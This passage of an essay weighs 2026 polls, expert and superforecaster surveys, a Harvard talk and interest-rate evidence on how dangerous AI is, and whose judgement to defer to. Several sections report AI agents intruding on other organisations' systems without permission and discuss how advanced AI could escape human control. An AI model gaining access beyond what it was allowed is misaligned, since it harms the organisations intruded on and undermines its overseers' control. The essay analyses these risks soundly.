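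Britain provides a partial check on whether party politics explains American worry about AI, because the American parties have much less influence there. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, in the same week as several warnings about AI. American party politics is unlikely to explain why Britons became more worried. They could have been responding to the warnings or to the same advances in AI that Americans had noticed, and their worry may already have been growing before that week.

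### An audience at Harvard

Polls can't easily show what would happen if more people heard the case for worrying about AI. Kestin and Soares measured this at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

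About 180 people attended, and 89 of them filled in an anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The median overstates the change. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if increases and decreases were equally probable.

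People who had heard less about the subject changed their minds more. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Heard or read beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

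The last row is based on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is very weak evidence about experts. The rest of the pattern has at least two explanations. Newcomers may have learned arguments that the others had already taken into account. Or newcomers may be easier for any confident speaker to persuade, in which case a good sceptic might have moved them just as far the other way. Nobody in the study heard only a sceptic, so the results fit either explanation. Some people may also have given higher estimates because they felt that was expected after such a talk, although the survey was anonymous. And 40 people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the measured effect is too large.

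A bigger problem is that few of these people were calm to begin with. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title says that everyone will die. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Even attendees who had heard little about the subject gave estimates about as high as everyone else's.

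The event therefore can't show what calm people would think if they heard the warnings. To find out, researchers could recruit people who say AI doesn't worry them, have some listen to Soares and others to an equally able sceptic, and question them all again a few months later.

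## Whose judgement to defer to on AI risk

Most people can't check for themselves how dangerous AI is, whether or not they worry about it. They depend on *deference*, which means adopting someone else's judgement because that person is better placed to judge, without checking their reasons. People could defer to the general public, AI researchers, staff at AI companies, trained forecasters or investors, and these groups give very different answers.

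### Would ordinary people be alarmed?

Someone who defers to the public might say that ordinary people would be alarmed if AI were really that dangerous. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If AI posed a serious danger, specialists could already detect signs of it.
2. Specialists who saw such signs would publish them.
3. The news would reach the public.
4. The public would become alarmed.
5. The public is not alarmed.
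6. So AI probably doesn't pose a serious danger.

Whether specialists could already detect the danger depends on which danger people mean. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. These incidents are signs that the companies don't fully control their agents, but they are weaker evidence about whether a far more capable AI could escape human control for good. Most people who fear that outcome think the AI that could cause it doesn't exist yet, so they wouldn't expect a catastrophe to have happened already. As with a dam failure, there might be no earlier harm on that scale to warn people.

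Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which some participants expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and push governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, each year without such a disaster is some evidence of safety.

Specialists do publish what worries them. AI companies hold most of the data on their own systems, as asbestos manufacturers did on their products, but the AI companies' staff have spoken much more freely. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying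 that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The companies have also disclosed some of their agents' intrusions, but outsiders can't tell how many others they have kept quiet about.

The warnings have reached the public too. In October, Harford (2026) described the term "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", as "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. A poll taken a few years earlier would have found many more people who were calm because they had not heard the warnings.

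Most Americans say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks, but hardly any name it as the country's main problem. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI's test scores but overestimated how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

The argument therefore fails on either measure of alarm. A serious danger probably would lead people to say they are concerned when asked, but they already say this about AI. The public is calm in the sense that few people name AI unprompted as the main problem, but people rarely name a future danger that way even when it is serious.

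### How large each group thinks the danger is

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and *superforecasters*, who have exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as 2%. The institute defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

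Many people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting on threats to human survival. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports the view of Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The table also includes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its CEO.

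| Who | Chance of what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Public | AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 35% |
| AI experts | The same event | 62% |
| Superforecasters | The same event | 70% |
| AI experts | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |
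| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% |
| Amodei | Human extinction within a few decades | 25% |

The gap between the experts and the company staff is wider than the difference between these numbers, because the experts' 2% includes disasters that most of humanity would survive. Their estimate of extinction by 2050 should therefore be lower. Some specialists give no number. For example, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon.

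The public is the calmest of the three groups about the smaller event, although most Americans say they worry about human survival. People can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely, and answering the question also requires estimating a probability, which many people rarely do.

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Yet O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk. In the summer of 2024 they had emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%),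 and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

The two results are compatible for much the same reason that most Americans can worry about AI while only 1% call technology the country's main problem. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which measures salience. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction decades from now could easily answer "misinformation", which is already doing harm. The 3% figure shows that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible.

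Critics also object to how AI Impacts asked its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that the questions came from an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey used four wordings, three of which gave a median of 5% and the fourth 10%. This answers the suspicion that one odd wording produced the result well, but it doesn't address O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection that researchers may have no special knowledge from which to derive such a probability. Harford makes a similar complaint about P(doom), which he describes as making up a number. But this objection is no reason for calm, because it applies to an estimate of 0.1% as well as to one of 25%.

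Both surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that over half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could hold that view about policy whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or at 50%.

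### Who has forecast AI best

Nobody can yet score these estimates of catastrophe, but we can check what the same groups predicted about AI's abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. Four were about AI: three on tests of language models and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

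| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as a single typical result, they favour the experts' view by about 3 to 1.

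Even that may be too generous to the experts. In the same tournament, specialists were further off than superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field whether or not it happens, so they can seem insightful when it does.

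Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile. Neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

Later results are similar, though superforecasters have been catching up. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers the same people gave in the summer of 2025 and nine months later. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by only 0.07. The public also expected AI to first complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of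 the time in 2037, while experts said 2030 and superforecasters 2028.

Some expert forecasts went out of date quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI scores on a coding benchmark reached the median expert's prediction for 2030 soon after the survey closed. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

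In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders, who had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, came closest but were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also scored his own forecasts and found them too slow.

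Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will progress isn't necessarily right about how dangerous it will be. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. But the speed of progress does affect the size of the risk. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow, and at 5% if it is so rapid that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

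The experts' overall estimate of 2% is what we would get by giving the rapid path a 25% chance and the slow path 75%. Someone who thinks the experts have again underestimated progress might give the rapid path 80%, and the estimate would then be:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%

This sum is only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly and progress could fall somewhere in between. Still, correcting the experts' estimate for speed about doubles it, which leaves it far below Amodei's 25%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about something else, probably how hard advanced AI will be to control and how well people will respond, and nobody has a track record on those questions.

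AI models are becoming a source of forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute now publishes a group of models' estimates of catastrophic risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. Forecasts of catastrophic risk are among the hardest to test, since forecasters get almost no feedback on them.

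### Selection, money and the wrong kind of skill

The AI safety leaders' median of 25% may mainly reflect who chose to work on AI safety. Suppose that 1,000 people study the arguments about AI and 100 of them find the danger alarming. If half of the alarmed people and 5% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 50 members who are alarmed and 45 who are not. A survey of the field would then find a worried majority, although nine in ten people who studied the arguments were not alarmed. One reader of the survey also complained that the organisers had partly invited people who already agreed with them, and had asked participants to read memos by central figures before the poll.

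Selection can also make a group look too calm. People who think AI is dangerous may refuse to build it or leave, as Coxon did, and a later survey of the company's staff would miss them. Similarly, a poll of people living below a dam misses worried residents who have moved away. Few people would spend a career on a technology they thought did more harm than good, so it isn't surprising that 87% of AI researchers think AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks.

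Money is another reason for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. That covers company staff whose shares gain value as AI advances, but also safety organisations whose donors fund them because they think AI is dangerous. Employees who warn about their own company's product are usually more credible because they could lose something by doing so, but it matters how much they stand to lose. Coxon gave up a job. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Its signatories could carry on working as before, so each signature is weaker evidence than a resignation.

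More than a thousand people signed, but their judgements aren't fully independent, because they work at a few companies, read the same research and know many of the same people. They do have experience of unreleased systems that outsiders lack, so it would be more useful to learn what they have seen than how many of them signed.

Experts also disagree too much for "defer to the experts" to be clear advice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) traced about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The choice of expert can therefore matter as much as that expert's uncertainty. Using the median forecast avoids this choice, and in the 2022 tournament the median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But the median is less helpful if most of the panel makes the same mistake,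 as with the speed of AI progress.

Skill at building AI may also have little to do with skill at forecasting its harms. A researcher who designs faster training methods knows a lot about what the next model will be able to do, but may know much less about how hospitals will use it, whether criminals can get hold of it or how quickly governments will react. A superforecaster may judge governments better but misjudge the next model, as the tournament showed.

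It therefore makes sense to defer to different people on different parts of the question of AI risk. AI researchers and company staff have the best record of predicting how fast AI's abilities will grow, provided we assume that what company leaders promise will arrive somewhat late. People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour are the best source on how those systems behave now. Superforecasters may be better at judging how institutions will respond, although the tournament did not show that they are better than specialists in general. On whether people could control AI much more capable than themselves, no group has earned much deference, so the arguments matter more than who makes them.

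### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the best-known arguments for calm in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform economies because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, since businesses, laws and habits take time to change. They also distinguish between an AI's capability and its power, arguing that a very capable system can do great damage only if it has access to money, machines or other systems, and that people can restrict that access without making the AI itself trustworthy.

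They expect AI accidents and misuse, and want governments to make societies more resilient to both. O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers see AI in much the same way, since these researchers worry mainly about how people will use it.

The poor record of AI forecasts is less of a problem for this view than the incidents in which AI agents intruded on other organisations' systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how fast society adopts AI, so AI could pass every test years early without refuting it. The intrusions challenge that claim more directly, because the victims had not adopted those agents or given them access. An AI that can gain access without permission doesn't have to wait for cautious institutions to hand over control. Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that companies found the intrusions, and that better security is the kind of ordinary precaution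 they recommend.

If AI is a normal technology, incidents should stay limited and become easier to contain as defences improve, whereas if the more worried specialists are right, incidents should become harder to contain as AI becomes more capable. The number of incidents and the time people took to stop each one would be better evidence on this than a poll of the public or researchers.

### What interest rates imply

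Investors are another possible guide, because they can lose a lot of money by being wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to argue that financial markets did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within the next few decades.

People save less if they expect to be much richer in future, because the extra money will matter less to them then. They also save less if they expect to be dead. Either belief makes lenders scarcer, which pushes interest rates up. Under simple assumptions:

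real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + yearly growth

Suppose that impatience, meaning people's preference for spending sooner, adds 1 percentage point to the real interest rate, and that people expect the economy to grow by 1.5% a year. The real rate would then be 2.5%. If they expected AI to raise growth to 10% a year, the real rate would be 11%. Actual rates were far lower, so the economists concluded that investors didn't expect such growth soon.

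The argument is much weaker as evidence against extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, close to Hubinger's estimate, is about 1% a year. If every investor believed it, the real rate in the example would rise only from 2.5% to about 3.5%. A 2% chance by 2050 would add less than 0.1 percentage points. Real rates move more than that for ordinary reasons, so nobody could pick out a small fear of extinction from the data. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was below zero for most of 2021 and above 2% in 2025, a rise that owed much to central banks' fight against inflation.

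Later research looked at shorter periods to get round this problem. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. So investors did not take those releases as signs of approaching catastrophe. But there were few releases, and other news can move bond prices in the same weeks.

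Investors also have little incentive to predict extinction correctly. They would not be alive to collect on a bet, so they could benefit only by borrowing and spending more beforehand. Their slow reaction to COVID-19 is another reason to doubt their judgement. Market prices are decent evidence that investors did not expect explosive economic growth, but very weak evidence about a catastrophe of the size most experts discuss.

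### Applying the same standard to alarm

People who fear AI have often said the public's earlier calm proved nothing, since most people had never looked into the subject. Some now cite public alarm to support their view. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Whether citing this alarm is consistent depends on why they dismissed the calm.

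Suppose someone thinks the public reacts mainly to headlines and politics, and would become alarmed about 5% of hazards whether they were serious or minor. Calm and alarm would then both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so that person should ignore both as evidence of how serious a hazard is.

They may instead have thought that news of a danger rarely got through. In the earlier example of a weak chain from detection to alarm, calm had a ratio of about 0.91 and alarm a ratio of 2.8. Someone with this view can consistently give the alarm much more weight than they gave the calm. But as with the bear tracks, if they treat alarm as evidence of danger, they must also treat the earlier calm as at least slight evidence of safety.

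The same test applies to people who found the earlier calm reassuring. If they thought ordinary people would have noticed a real danger, they should take the alarm of 2026 seriously, rather than dismiss the public as easily frightened only because it no longer agrees with them.

The alarm of autumn 2026 deserves more weight than the earlier calm only if its causes depend more on how dangerous AI is than the causes of the calm did. Some of them probably do. AI agents would break into other systems more often if companies were losing control of them, and company staff would be more likely to warn the public if they had seen something frightening. Other causes have little to do with the danger of losing control. Party politics seems to have made Democrats more worried than Republicans, and some people are thinking of their jobs when they tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

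The parts of public opinion that do depend on the danger come from incidents and warnings, which anyone can read about directly. The public's reaction then adds very little evidence, just as followers who repeat a guru's opinion add none. For example, suppose intrusions like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if AI is seriously dangerous and a 60% chance if it is not, since companies run huge numbers of agents and some will go wrong either way. The intrusions then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise a 10% estimate of serious danger to about 14%. Raising the estimate again because the intrusions frightened the public would count them twice.

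### What the public can still decide

Even if everyone agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 2%, they could disagree about whether to accept it, and expertise in AI wouldn't settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 800 million people, so a 2% chance means at least 16 million expected deaths. Some people might accept that risk for the sake of new medicines and an end to poverty, while others might refuse because many of the people who would die never agreed to the gamble.

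Specialists' tolerance for risk can be lower than their governments' policies suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. Of these, 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. These professionals may know more than other people about how much AI leadership matters to the country's security. But how much danger to accept in exchange is a question of values, and their answers to it count no more than anyone else's.

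The public may also reasonably accept less risk than researchers do because it expects to gain less. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 British survey. The public and the researchers chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. Better information about what AI can do might change people's minds if they are wrong about the benefits, but it won't address their objection if they expect the benefits to go mostly to others.

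Some poll results are best read as people's decisions about what matters. Most Americans in the October Associated Press poll wanted their government to keep AI under human control. That is good evidence of what Americans want their government to prevent, but almost no evidence of how likely people are to lose control of AI.

Most polls mix the two questions, because a person who wants AI to slow down may think the danger is large or may think even a small danger is unacceptable. Pollsters could separate them by asking some people to suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 2% and others to suppose that it is 25%, then asking both groups whether development should continue and what benefits would justify it. The answers would show how much risk people will accept, and would not depend on their own estimates of the risk.

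Somebody outside the companies has to make this decision, because the companies say they can't easily make it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. An employee who finds the risk unacceptable can resign, but the race continues. Governments can set limits for every company in their territory and negotiate with other countries about the rest. In a democracy, they also answer to voters, most of whom will never be able to check the estimates themselves.
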